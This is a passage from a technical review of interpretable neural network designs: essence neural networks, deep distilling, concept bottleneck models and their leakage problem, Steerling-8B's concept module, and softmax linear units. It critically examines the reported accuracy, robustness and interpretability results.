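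|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.22% | 0.02% | 13.4 min | 4.7 min |
| Convex shapes | 6.93% | 7.06% | 46.3 min | 17.4 min |
| MNIST, no convolution | 2.73% | 1.62% | 22.5 min | 39.8 min |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 2.35% | 1.03% | 61.0 min | 41.5 min |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.86% | 0.93% | 123.5 min | 49.8 min |

The convolutional versions begin with filters that scan the image for small patterns. To make these filters without gradient descent, the program cuts small windows out of the training images, clusters the windows, and fits a support-vector machine to separate each cluster's average from the rest. After two such layers, the ordinary essence algorithm builds the rest of the network.

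Blazek and Lin call the essence networks' accuracy comparable to that of their counterparts, which is generous. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, the plain essence network made 273 errors and its counterpart made 162. The small convolutional essence network made 235, more than twice its counterpart's 103. The large convolutional one made seven fewer errors than its counterpart, too small a difference to count as an improvement. Its 0.86% error rate is still good for a network with so little gradient training.

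The large network used 3,167 differentia neurons to get that result, compared with 127 in the small one, and many more filters. The small gradient-trained network already had an error of 1.03%. Comparing networks of the same size shows how well each performs at that size, but not how small a gradient-trained network could be and still match the essence network.

The essence network took longer to train in four of the five comparisons. Blazek and Lin ran everything on a single machine, without a graphics processor or splitting up the work. Both methods could be much faster on better hardware, because gradient descent runs well on graphics processors and the pairwise neurons can be fitted independently. The times are therefore a poor guide to how the methods would compare today, but they don't support the claim that essence networks take no longer to train.

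### A rule from 56 images

Essence networks did much better on tasks that have a simple rule. In one, Blazek and Lin trained a network to tell horizontal from vertical using just 56 images, each 28 by 28 pixels. Every image was black except for one white stripe, a pixel wide, that filled a whole row or a whole column. They then tested the network on shapes that it had never seen:

| Test images | Essence error | Gradient error |
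|---|---|---|
| Shorter horizontal and vertical lines | 0% | 7.3% |
| Diagonal lines, wider than tall or taller than wide | 0% | 31.7% |
| Outlines of boxes | 0% | 32.8% |

The test set covered every possible height and width except squares, with up to 50 positions for each.

One can work out by hand what the first layer learns. Each stripe is its own subconcept, so there are 28 × 28 = 784 pairs of a row and a column, and each pair crosses at one pixel. The widest gap between two single images has its boundary exactly halfway between them. The weights come out positive on the column's pixels, equally negative on the row's pixels and zero at the crossing, with a bias of zero:

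w·x + b = k × (white pixels in the column − white pixels in the row)

Blazek and Lin made the constant k very large for tasks like this, so that a neuron outputs 1 if the column has more white, 0 if the row has more, and 0.5 if they tie. They call such a network symbolic. It can be read as a program with three steps:

1. For each crossing, compare the amount of white in its row and its column.
2. For each row and column, use these comparisons to decide whether it is "present" in the image.
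3. Answer "horizontal" if more rows than columns are present, and otherwise "vertical".

The program printed in the 2020 paper needs correcting. The first step refers to row and column n on every pass instead of the current row and column, and the second uses a variable, d, that the program never defines. The written description also leaves out how many comparisons a row or column has to win. A majority can't be enough, because a single horizontal stripe puts one white pixel in every column, so each column beats the 27 blank rows and loses only to the stripe. The program works if a row or column has to win every comparison.

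A 4-by-4 image of a shallow diagonal line might have two white pixels on the left of the second row and two on the right of the third. The rows then contain 0, 2, 2 and 0 white pixels, and each column contains 1. The second and third rows have more white pixels than every column, so both are present. Each column has more than the two blank rows but fewer than the other two, so no column is present. With two rows and no columns present, the program outputs "horizontal". On this reading, the whole program checks whether the fullest row has more white pixels than the fullest column, which explains why it also works for boxes.

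Blazek and Lin tested whether gradient descent could find an equally good solution. They trained networks of many sizes and picked the ones that did best on the test shapes, which biased the comparison in favour of gradient descent, but none was perfect. They also added noise to the essence network's weights and continued training with gradient descent. The resulting network was no longer perfect on diagonals once the noise exceeded 1% of the average weight, or on boxes once it exceeded 3%.

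These are good controls, and the gap between 0% and 32% is too large to be luck. But the task suits the method extremely well, because the widest-gap boundary between a row and a column is a comparison of their white pixels, which is almost the whole rule. The method might do less well on a task whose rule doesn't follow from halfway boundaries between training examples.

### Routes, trees and logic

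Three other tasks used symbolic networks. The simplest was to learn all 16 logical functions of two inputs, such as AND and XOR, from their 64 possible cases. Neither kind of network made any errors, but Blazek and Lin could redraw the essence network, which had four neurons in each hidden layer, as a logic circuit.

The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city and returns to the start. The network received the 45 distances between ten cities, along with a marker for the current city, and had to choose the next city. In each of its 90 training examples, only one city remained, at distance 0, and the cities already visited were at distance 10.

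The essence network then planned whole routes on 5,000 random maps, each one unit on a side. Its routes were as long as those of the nearest-neighbour method, which always goes to the closest unvisited city, though it needed its deliberation procedure to break ties. The gradient-trained network had learned its training examples perfectly, but its routes were on average 2.04 units longer.

The neurons are easy to interpret here. Of the 405 differentiae, 360 compare two possible next cities from a given starting point, and the other 45 distinguish which of two cities is the current one. But the network hasn't solved the travelling-salesman problem, since going to the nearest city often leads to a longer route than necessary. Blazek and Lin also put the right city at distance 0 to teach a general rule, so the rule comes partly from how they designed the examples.

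The last task was to build small decision trees that reproduce a table of true-or-false values. After training on 20 examples that needed only one branch, the essence neural network could build much deeper trees. Their average depth matched that of trees built by CART, a standard method, while the gradient-trained network's trees were 0.79 nodes deeper on average.

### Noise and adversarial attacks

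Blazek and Lin then added random noise to the MNIST and rectangle test images, with 20 repetitions at each noise level, and found that the essence networks tolerated more noise than the comparison networks.

They also used an adversarial attack called the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the loss:

attacked image = image + ε × sign(slope of the loss at each pixel)

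The researchers increased ε, the size of the change to each test image, until the network misclassified it. Essence networks withstood changes several times larger than the gradient-trained networks did, and attacks designed for the gradient-trained networks didn't fool them. The advantage grew when both networks were larger.

This attack takes a single step in one direction, while stronger attacks take many steps and recalculate the slope each time. A network can also resist it without being robust, because neurons whose firing is stuck near 0 or 1 may give the attacker a useless slope. On MNIST, however, attacks designed for the essence network fooled the gradient-trained network more easily than they fooled the essence network itself, so their direction must have been useful. The essence networks are probably more robust than plain networks of the same size, but it is hard to say by how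 much without testing stronger attacks.

### Deep distilling

The orientation network has about 660,000 weights and biases, but it can be translated into a program only about a dozen lines long. All 784 differentia neurons do the same comparison in different places, so one loop can replace them. The 2020 paper gives the program in pseudocode, a sketch that a computer can't run directly.

*Deep Distilling* (Blazek, Venkatesh and Lin, 2021; journal version 2024) automated the translation of essence neural networks into code. Its program groups neurons with similar patterns of connections and writes loops, logical conditions and intermediate variables that perform the same computation. The resulting code is equivalent to the network, so it has no reconstruction error, unlike a sparse autoencoder, and anyone can test the explanation by running it.

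Other methods for finding a program from data search through combinations of possible functions. In *Distilling generalizable rules from data using Essence Neural Networks*, Lin argues that starting from a trained network instead makes the method more flexible in the type and size of problem it can handle.

One test used cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state according to fixed rules. In the simplest kind, each cell is on or off, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule set assigns "on" or "off" to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rule sets. According to UT Southwestern's *UTSW team’s new AI method may lead to ‘automated scientists’* (2024), the method used grids from only 16 of them to produce a single algorithm that was correct for all 256.

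In the orientation task, the distilled program also accurately classified harder test images, including zigzags, dotted lines, gradients and several lines at once. A third kind of task was optimisation, where no short program is known to find the best answer every time. Blazek and colleagues report that the distilled rules for optimisation resembled methods that people had designed and did as well or better.

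This is the most convincing evidence for explainable neurons in the line of work. A short program that reproduces every output explains how the parts combine, which labels for single neurons don't do. The program also works on problems far larger than the training examples, which would be unlikely if it had only memorised them.

But all these tasks seem to have fairly short programs, like tic-tac-toe in Lillicrap and Kording's argument, and recognising handwritten digits probably doesn't. The digit network's neurons fire at values between 0 and 1, and its differentiae compare 60 irregular clusters, so no obvious loop could replace them. Deep distilling therefore doesn't refute Lillicrap and Kording's doubt about digit networks.

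Researchers can also extract a program from a network that wasn't built from distinctions. Eric Michaud and colleagues' method, which *Opening the AI Black Box* describes as a proof of principle, does this with networks trained by gradient descent. It has to determine how the network stores numbers before it can write the code, a step that symbolic essence networks largely avoid.

### What a neuron's purpose leaves unexplained

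Blazek and Lin's program builds every neuron for a specific purpose, but that doesn't establish what makes the neuron fire or what its firing does.

A differentia neuron that separates one kind of 4 from one kind of 9 is trained on only those two clusters, but in the running network it receives every image, including 0s and 7s. Each of these falls on one side of the boundary, so the neuron may fire strongly for most 0s. The description "more like this 4 than this 9" is still technically correct, but few people could use it to predict how the neuron responds to a 0. Consistent with this, Blazek and Lin found that differentia neurons fired in broad, distributed patterns, while subconcept neurons were much more selective.

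In the fourth step, each subconcept neuron has access to every surviving differentia, not just its own, so it can also use one for something other than its original purpose. The neuron for closed 4s could rely partly on a neuron built to separate 3s from 8s, if 4s consistently fall on one side of that boundary. Blazek and Lin found that each subconcept relied heavily on only a handful of differentiae, which limits the problem. It would be useful to know how many of those were built to distinguish that subconcept.

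The subconcepts are another difficulty because they are unnamed clusters. In The Gradient, Blazek suggests that people can understand a discovered concept from examples, from the average of its members, or from the borderline cases that separate it from others. This works quite well for digits, since the average of a cluster of 4s looks like a slightly blurred 4 and a reader can see whether its top is closed. The average of a cluster of chest X-rays or dog photographs might be little more than a smudge. Blazek proposes judging the concepts by how well the trained network performs, but a cluster can help a network perform well without meaning anything to a person.

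The 2020 paper contains no test with human readers. It shows pictures of the weights, which look more orderly than those of the gradient-trained networks. In one experiment, Blazek and Lin deleted subconcept neurons one after another. The essence network stopped recognising digits one at a time, while the gradient-trained network's recognition declined haphazardly. They deleted neurons with similar firing patterns together, which makes an orderly decline more likely in any network with selective neurons, but the result is still good evidence that the subconcept neurons mostly serve one digit each.

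An easy, direct test would be to show people the average images of two clusters and ask them to predict how the matching differentia neuron responds to new digits, including digits from neither class. Researchers could repeat the test for subconcept neurons and compare the results with predictions people make from labels written for an ordinary network's neurons. People would probably do better with the subconcept neurons, because that second layer is selective.

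### The growing number of pairs

Suppose there are K subconcepts spread evenly over C classes. Leaving out pairs within the same class, the number of differentia neurons before pruning is

K²/2 × (1 − 1/C)

| Subconcepts | Classes | Pairs before pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 1,620 |
| 84 | 10 | about 3,170 |
| 8,000 | 1,000 | about 32 million |

The first two rows match the MNIST networks. The second is the large convolutional network, which Blazek and Lin didn't prune. The third is for a hypothetical classifier of 1,000 kinds of object with eight subconcepts each, about as many as each digit had. With 1,000 inputs per neuron, its first layer would have 32 billion weights.

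Pruning helps, but it still leaves too many neurons. It reduced the plain digit network from roughly 1,620 differentiae to 394, or about a quarter. The same reduction would leave eight million of the 32 million neurons, and the program has to fit all 32 million before it can discard any. Language is worse, because a model that chooses among 50,000 tokens would need 1.25 billion pairs even if each token had only one subconcept.

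Blazek and Lin correctly point out that their networks avoid the exponential growth of an older design that drew boundaries around individual training examples. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of subconcepts. Hierarchical subconcepts, which they list as a possible improvement, could help a lot. If the 1,000 classes fell into 25 groups of 40, such as dogs or vehicles, and the program compared subconcepts only within groups, it would need about 1.25 million differentiae, plus some to choose the group. This is also closer to Aristotle's scheme, in which a differentia separates members of the same class. It is unknown whether such a network would be accurate, because an early mistake about the group would be hard to correct.

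### Replication and use

In 2021, Blazek expected practical commercial applications within a few years, according to VentureBeat. In 2024, UT Southwestern still described drug discovery and advice to doctors as future uses. *Distilling data into code* (Bakarji, 2024), a commentary that accompanied the deep distilling paper, presents the method as a way to make what networks learn easier to interpret.

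All the evidence found for essence neural networks comes from the group that invented them. Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the web found no independent replication, no use by other groups and no detailed criticism. The searches weren't exhaustive, especially for 2025 and 2026, so such work may exist.

The plain digit network would be a good place to start a replication. It took less than 23 minutes to train on one machine in 2020, and each of its 394 differentia neurons has a specific pair of clusters to check its firing against.

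## Routing predictions through named concepts

Essence neural networks give every neuron a purpose, but their subconcepts are clusters without names. To build a concept bottleneck, someone first writes a list of named concepts, such as "black wings" or "bone spur", and then trains one layer of a network so that each unit fires for one concept on the list. The network has to base its answer on those units alone.

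### From image to concepts to label

The standard version comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, who converted ordinary image classifiers by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept. The resulting network has three parts. The first turns the image into concept scores, the second is the layer of concept units, and the third predicts the label from those units without seeing the image. Training lowers two kinds of loss together:

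total loss = label loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

The label loss measures how wrong the final answer is. Each concept loss measures how far one unit's output is from its concept's true value, so every training image needs concept labels as well as an answer. The number λ sets how much weight the concept losses get.

Koh and colleagues also tried training the parts separately, with the third part learning from the true concept labels. In another version they trained the parts in sequence, so the third part learned from the outputs of already trained concept units. They used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, and 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis from 0 to 3.

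| Network | Birds: wrong species | Knees: typical error in the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, trained separately | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Bottleneck, trained in sequence | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, trained jointly | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the X-rays but made the bird classifier worse. The concept units got only about 3% of bird concepts wrong, compared with 9% when the researchers tried to recover the same concepts from an ordinary network's activations.

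A bottleneck also lets people correct the network while it is running. If a radiologist sees that the "bone spur" unit has fired because of a flaw in the image, she can set the unit to zero, and the third part recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the units' outputs with the labels in the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The result is encouraging, but the experiment didn't involve real users, and the bird version assumed that experts never misidentify a concept.

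In another experiment, each species had its own type of background during training and a different one in the test. The ordinary network was wrong on 63% of birds and the joint bottleneck on 48%. The bottleneck probably did better because many species share a concept like "black wings", so it appeared against many backgrounds in training.

### Leakage

The third part of the network receives numbers, and a number between 0 and 1 can carry more than the answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose a network has to tell sparrows from finches and has a single concept unit, "has wings". Both birds have wings, so the unit should be useless for this task. But suppose it outputs 0.71 for sparrows and 0.74 for finches, and the third part calculates

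score for "finch" = 100 × (output − 0.725)

The score is −1.5 for a sparrow and 1.5 for a finch, which the sigmoid turns into 18% and 82% probabilities that the bird is a finch. The network now classifies both birds correctly, but anyone who inspects it will see only that it detected wings, a problem called leakage.

Gradient descent favors such a code because it lowers the label loss more than it raises the concept loss. With the usual loss for probabilities, −ln(probability of the right answer), lowering the unit's output from 0.74 to 0.71 on sparrows raises the concept loss by only 0.04, while raising the probability of the right species from 50% to 82% lowers the label loss by 0.49. Concept accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because both outputs are above 0.5 and count as correct.

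Leakage can also make corrections harmful. If a person corrects "has wings" to 1, the finch score jumps to 27.5 and the network classifies every sparrow as a finch. Koh and colleagues saw a milder case. When they gave the concept loss very little weight in a jointly trained knee network, replacing its predicted concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two active concept units. It did much better than chance, even though two such concepts give little information about most digits. This was possible because the two outputs record where an image lies along two directions. Images of the same digit tend to lie close together, so the outputs preserve some of the digits' structure.

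*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) studied the birds and X-rays again. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), the 2021 paper's saliency maps showed that continuous concept outputs let the third part use information about other concepts or the label. Saliency maps are weak evidence, but the digit result doesn't depend on them.

The bird labels probably make the problem worse. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels, so if most crows in the data have black wings, the target for "black wings" is 1 even in a photograph that hides the wings. The unit can then match the target only by using other parts of the image to identify the crow.

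Each of the remedies has a cost:

- **Train the third part separately.** If it only ever sees true labels of 0 and 1, it can't learn a code that depends on 0.71 and 0.74. For birds, this raised the error from 19.9% to 24.0%, though some of the joint network's advantage may itself have come from leakage.
- **Pass on probabilities instead of raw scores.** The joint bird network used the concept units' scores before the sigmoid. Using the probabilities made corrections work better but raised the error to 22.4%. It narrows the range of the code without removing it.
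- **Round each output to 0 or 1.** *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls these hard bottlenecks. Rounding makes 0.71 and 0.74 identical, but it also makes 0.51 and 0.99 identical, so the third part no longer knows which concepts were doubtful. Some later versions also model how concepts depend on one another.

Another approach is to measure the leakage, which *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines as the information about the label that is in the continuous outputs but not in the hard ones. With equal numbers of sparrows and finches, the "has wings" unit leaks one bit, which is all the information in the label.

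Researchers have also replaced each concept's single number with a list of numbers, which improves accuracy. But the list gives the network far more room to encode information other than the concept, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that such networks may be less interpretable than those with one number per concept.

### Concept units in a language model

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to text. The first version classifies passages, for example as positive or negative reviews. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, a smaller model scores how similar each passage is to each concept, and a concept layer learns to reproduce the scores. A linear layer then predicts the class. With 208 to 476 concepts per dataset, the networks came within about 0.6 percentage points of ordinary fine-tuned models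 on four datasets and slightly beat them on two.

Before training the concept layer, Sun and colleagues set a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belongs to a different class from the passage. ChatGPT listed "overpriced" as a reason for a negative review, so its target is zero in every positive review, including one that says the food was wonderful but overpriced. The unit therefore learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". This step raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average, which Sun and colleagues attribute to correcting bad scores. But the step is suspect because it deliberately uses the class to set concept scores, so it must also have leaked some of the answer into the concepts.

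The units still do roughly what their names suggest. When Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" unit, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive, and another language model judged that 79% of them complained about prices. Human raters scored the match between the concepts and the passages that most strongly activated their units at 4.1 out of 5, although this tests only the strongest activations.

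Generating text is much harder, because no short list of concepts is enough to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added a second layer of unnamed units beside the concept layer in Llama 3 8B. The network could use the unnamed units for everything, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict the concepts from those units, and trained the units to make the classifier fail. They then forced one concept unit on and checked whether the generated text matched that concept. On a dataset of four kinds of news, it matched 85% of the time with this extra training and 52% without it.

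The generated text became less predictable to an ordinary Llama model. On restaurant and business reviews, its perplexity (a measure of how surprising the text is) was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for the fine-tuned original. Sun and colleagues consider such differences unimportant because broken text can have a perplexity of around 500. The bigger limitation is that the news model had only four named concepts, which explain little about why it produced one word rather than another.

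### How Steerling-8B divides an output score

Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, applies the same design to a far larger set of concepts. Nearly everything known about it comes from Guide Labs, including the fullest account, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The model generates text by filling in masked tokens in blocks of 64, instead of always predicting the next token.

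Its concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output layer. At each token position, the transformer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h, which an ordinary model would pass straight to the output layer. The module writes h as a sum of three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The module has 33,732 known concepts, each with a name. It gives each one a value between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the concept's learned direction, a list of 4,096 numbers. The 101,196 unknown concepts work the same way but have no labels in training, so they resemble the features of a sparse autoencoder. The residual is whatever is left over. At each position, the finished model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones.

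The output layer is linear, so the score for each possible token splits into the same three parts. Suppose the model is writing about a football match and considering the word "goal". With invented numbers:

| Part | Value × effect on "goal" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Known: "association football" | 0.9 × 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Known: "match reports" | 0.5 × 1.0 | 0.5 |
| All unknown concepts | | 4.0 |
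| Residual | | 0.8 |
| Total score for "goal" | | 8.0 |

If someone removes "association football" from the sum and leaves everything else alone, the score falls by exactly 2.7.

Training combines four losses. The first is the ordinary loss for predicting masked tokens. The second makes the known concepts match their labels, the third makes the unknown concepts account for what the known ones leave out, and the fourth penalizes overlap in the information the two groups carry.

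The labels apply to passages, not tokens, so the second loss uses the probability that a concept appears somewhere in the passage. The model therefore only has to detect the concept on one token. If a unit's values on three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the probability for the passage is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.93.

To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues borrowed from Koh and colleagues' separate training by sometimes replacing the known concepts' values with the true labels before passing them on. In a test with a smaller model, they compared doing this half of the time with phasing it out early. Both versions predicted text equally well, but they differed when a language model judged whether the words each concept promoted fitted its name. The version that used true labels half of the time scored about 3.7 out of 5, and the one that phased them out scored about 2.6. This suggests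 that concept units can drift away from their names without making the model worse at predicting text.

### A library of 33,732 names

Nobody could write so many concepts by hand and label a trillion tokens with them. Madsen and colleagues automated the work in three stages:

1. A language model wrote tags for 44 million short passages, such as "video games" or "neutral tone". This gave about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were different.
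2. A program grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that didn't hang together. A language model named the rest, and repeated merging of near-duplicates reduced them to the final library.
3. A smaller model learned to assign the concepts to new passages and labelled the whole training corpus.

The labels are rough. A language model gave the concepts assigned in the third stage an average score of 2.94, on a scale where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 means "moderately present". Steerling's concept units learn to reproduce these labels, including their mistakes.

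Madsen and colleagues also asked whether people recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, they listed words that are unusually common in passages with that label. Nine annotators saw only the words, suggested a name and rated how coherent the list was. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and noise in 17%, with the rest borderline. For 34 of the concepts, eight annotators then rated several names without knowing where they came from:

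| Source of the name | Average fit, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The library | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the library's taxonomy | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that the library's names describe real patterns in text. It doesn't show that Steerling's units fire for the patterns they are named after, because the annotators never saw when a unit fired.

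### Measuring the concept units

The developers report four measures after each stage of training. The middle stage trained the model on 150 billion more tokens, with extra mathematics and code, and the last stage was instruction tuning.

| Measure | First stage | Middle stage | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between known and unknown concepts (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
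| Share of the score from concepts | 85% | 88% | 89% |
| Fit between names and promoted words, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The concept loss is tiny mostly because almost every concept is absent from almost every passage. In a test, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per passage. A module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0022, so a loss of 0.002 is hardly evidence that the module uses the text.

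*Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' release announcement for the model, gives a more useful figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts. AUC is the chance that a unit responds more strongly to a passage with the concept than to one without it. But it has the same weakness as balanced accuracy when concepts are rare. At eight labels per passage, the average concept appears in about one passage in 4,000. A unit that fired for 95% of the passages with the concept and 5% of those without it would have an AUC of 95%, yet over 99% of its firing would be on the wrong passages. Steerling's units may be much better than this, but showing it would require precision and recall figures.

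The share of the score from concepts is the size of the known and unknown parts divided by the size of all three parts, or (3.2 + 4.0)/8.0 = 90% in the "goal" example. Only 40% of that score comes from concepts with names. The formula also ignores signs, so it can overstate how much the concepts contribute. If the known part were 5, the unknown part −5 and the residual 1, the concepts would get 91% of the credit even though they cancel out and the residual supplies the whole score.

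The fit between names and promoted words is the most convincing of the four, because it concerns how a unit's firing affects the output and the first stage of training didn't directly aim for it. An average just below 4 means most promoted words suit the name, with some noise. However, a language model gave the ratings, and many concepts could still be bad despite that average.

### Scaling and performance

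Many researchers expect interpretable networks to perform worse, and a model this size is an opportunity to check whether the penalty grows. Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary next-token models and masked-token models, with and without the concept module, at several sizes. For each kind, they fitted a curve of the form

lowest loss = constant × compute^(−s)

where a larger s means that the loss falls faster as computing power increases.

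| Model | s without concepts | s with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Masked-token | 0.053 | 0.072 |

Ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 13% for the ordinary next-token model and 15% for the version with concepts. The developers conclude that the concept module imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as scale increases. The version with concepts probably seems to scale better than it does, as they recognise, because the module holds 89% of all parameters at the smallest size. Those models do badly, so any larger one looks like a big improvement. The module's share is about 4% in Steerling-8B.

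The paired runs, which compare models with and without concepts, cover much less than the three orders of magnitude of compute that Madsen and colleagues describe. The models without concepts used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, and those with concepts used between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰, so the ranges overlap only from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰, a factor of ten. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times more than the largest paired run, and its makers compare it with other organisations' models instead of the same model without the concept module. Their curve for smaller models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. The prediction is fairly close for such a large extrapolation, but it doesn't show what the same model would have achieved without concepts.

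The four interpretability measures also tended to improve with compute for both kinds of model. Larger models had lower concept loss and less overlap between known and unknown concepts, while training on more text mainly improved the fit between names and promoted words. This is encouraging, though the measures have the weaknesses described above.

On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B did as follows against other open models of about the same size, before instruction tuning:

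| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 11% below them, which its makers describe as "within approximately 10%". The other models used between 2 and 16 times more compute, so this is a strong result for such a constrained model. But they date from 2023 to 2025 and differ from Steerling in data and training, not only in lacking a concept module, so the gap doesn't measure how much the concept module lowers the score.

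The gap is wider after instruction tuning. Steerling-8B averages 33.6 on six benchmarks, about 26% lower than the 45.4 average for five of its peers. Differences in tuning could explain some of this, but the gap after tuning is still the more relevant one for anyone choosing a model to answer questions.

### Are exact contributions enough?

Training concept units to match labels may produce a model that only looks interpretable. The units are trained to detect the concepts, so good detection scores can't show that the model relies on those concepts when it predicts a word.

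The makers reply that the concepts are part of the calculation. Each one makes an exact contribution to the output score, unlike a label attached to a neuron afterwards. This answers the crudest version of the objection, since a unit with a contribution of 2.7 does affect the score. But the exactness proves very little, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. The three parts therefore always add up to the transformer's original output. If we replaced the concept values in the "goal" example with random ones, so that the known part became 1.0 and the unknown part −2.0, the residual would become 9.0 and the total would still be 8.0. One could attach a module of meaningless concepts to any language model and get equally exact contributions.

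The size of the residual matters more. During training, Madsen and colleagues randomly dropped some of the residual, which pushes the model to use the concepts. Guide Labs reports that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is much better evidence than the algebra that the model uses its concepts, and it probably does. However, the test covered known and unknown concepts together, so the model could be relying mostly on the unnamed ones. The makers also trained a smaller model without any residual, which reached only 31% on one benchmark, compared with 36% for the version with it.

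Knowing a unit's exact contribution also doesn't guarantee that its name is right. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a "sports" unit that also carries hidden information about gender. Its contribution to every word would be exact, but "sports" would still be an incomplete explanation. This is the same problem as with "has wings", except that here the hidden information could be encoded across 33,732 units.

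The exact contributions also don't predict what happens when someone steers the model. To make Steerling write about a concept, its makers add the concept's direction to the transformer's layers below the module, and later layers then process it in ways that the sum doesn't describe. After the first stage of training, about a third of concepts never activated at any steering strength, so the makers added training specifically for steering. The steered text then averaged 1.25 out of 2 for expressing the concept and 1.06 out of 2 for quality. Before that training, describing the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 and 1.59.

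The objection therefore still holds in a weaker form. Steerling's concepts probably matter to its output, but it is uncertain how much of their effect their names explain. Outsiders could test this, because Guide Labs has released the base model's weights. They could round the known concepts' values to 0 or 1 and see how much worse the predictions become, which would reveal leakage. They could also remove the unknown concepts and the residual together, or compare a unit's firing with human labels on ordinary text. No independent evaluation of this kind appears to have come out yet.

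### The transformer underneath

Madsen and colleagues don't claim to explain every neuron. The concept module holds about 4% of Steerling's parameters, and most of the rest are in 32 transformer layers that are as opaque as any others. Most of the computation happens before the concepts appear, so the module can show that "association football" raised the score for "goal", but not how the model identified the passage as being about football or combined the teams, the score and the time remaining to predict what came next.

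Steerling has two other tools, but neither fills this gap. One estimates how much each token of the prompt affected the output by comparing it with a masked token. Because the model saw masked tokens throughout training, this avoids the unnatural states that spoil many ablations. The tool identifies which words mattered, but not what the layers did with them. The other tool finds training passages similar to the output. The release announcement described these as the training data that "drove the output", but the later paper claims only similarity.

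A concept unit's effect on the output is easy to understand, because it is one multiplication per word. Its activation is harder to explain, because it depends on 4,096 unnamed numbers, each computed through 32 layers. Adding more concepts at the end wouldn't change that. To explain those layers, researchers would have to either study their neurons, with all the methods and problems described earlier, or train the layers so that each neuron has few enough connections to follow.

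## Training networks with few connections

An MLP neuron in an ordinary transformer has one weight for reading each number in the residual stream and another for writing to it. If the stream has 2,048 numbers, the neuron has 4,096 connections, too many to trace by hand. Researchers can instead train a network to keep only a few of these connections, so that each neuron has a short list of inputs and outputs. This limit also makes it harder for the network to mix concepts. A neuron can read a concept with a single weight if one number in the stream represents it. If the concept is instead a pattern over 50 numbers, every neuron that uses it needs 50 weights, which quickly uses up the few connections allowed.

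### The softmax linear unit

An earlier attempt to discourage such patterns left the connections alone. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the neurons' nonlinear function. Instead of treating each neuron separately, their softmax linear unit (SoLU) makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of weighted sums for the whole layer. Softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives the largest numbers by far the largest shares. In a layer of four neurons, this has roughly the following effect:

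| Weighted sums | Activations after SoLU |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

A concept that activates one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a concept spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size.

To see whether this helped, the researchers inspected 60 random neurons from each of five SoLU models and five ordinary ones, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without it.

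On its own, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary model 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a normalisation step, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. But this step also enlarges any pattern that SoLU has shrunk. The researchers suspect superposition survived in the small activations.

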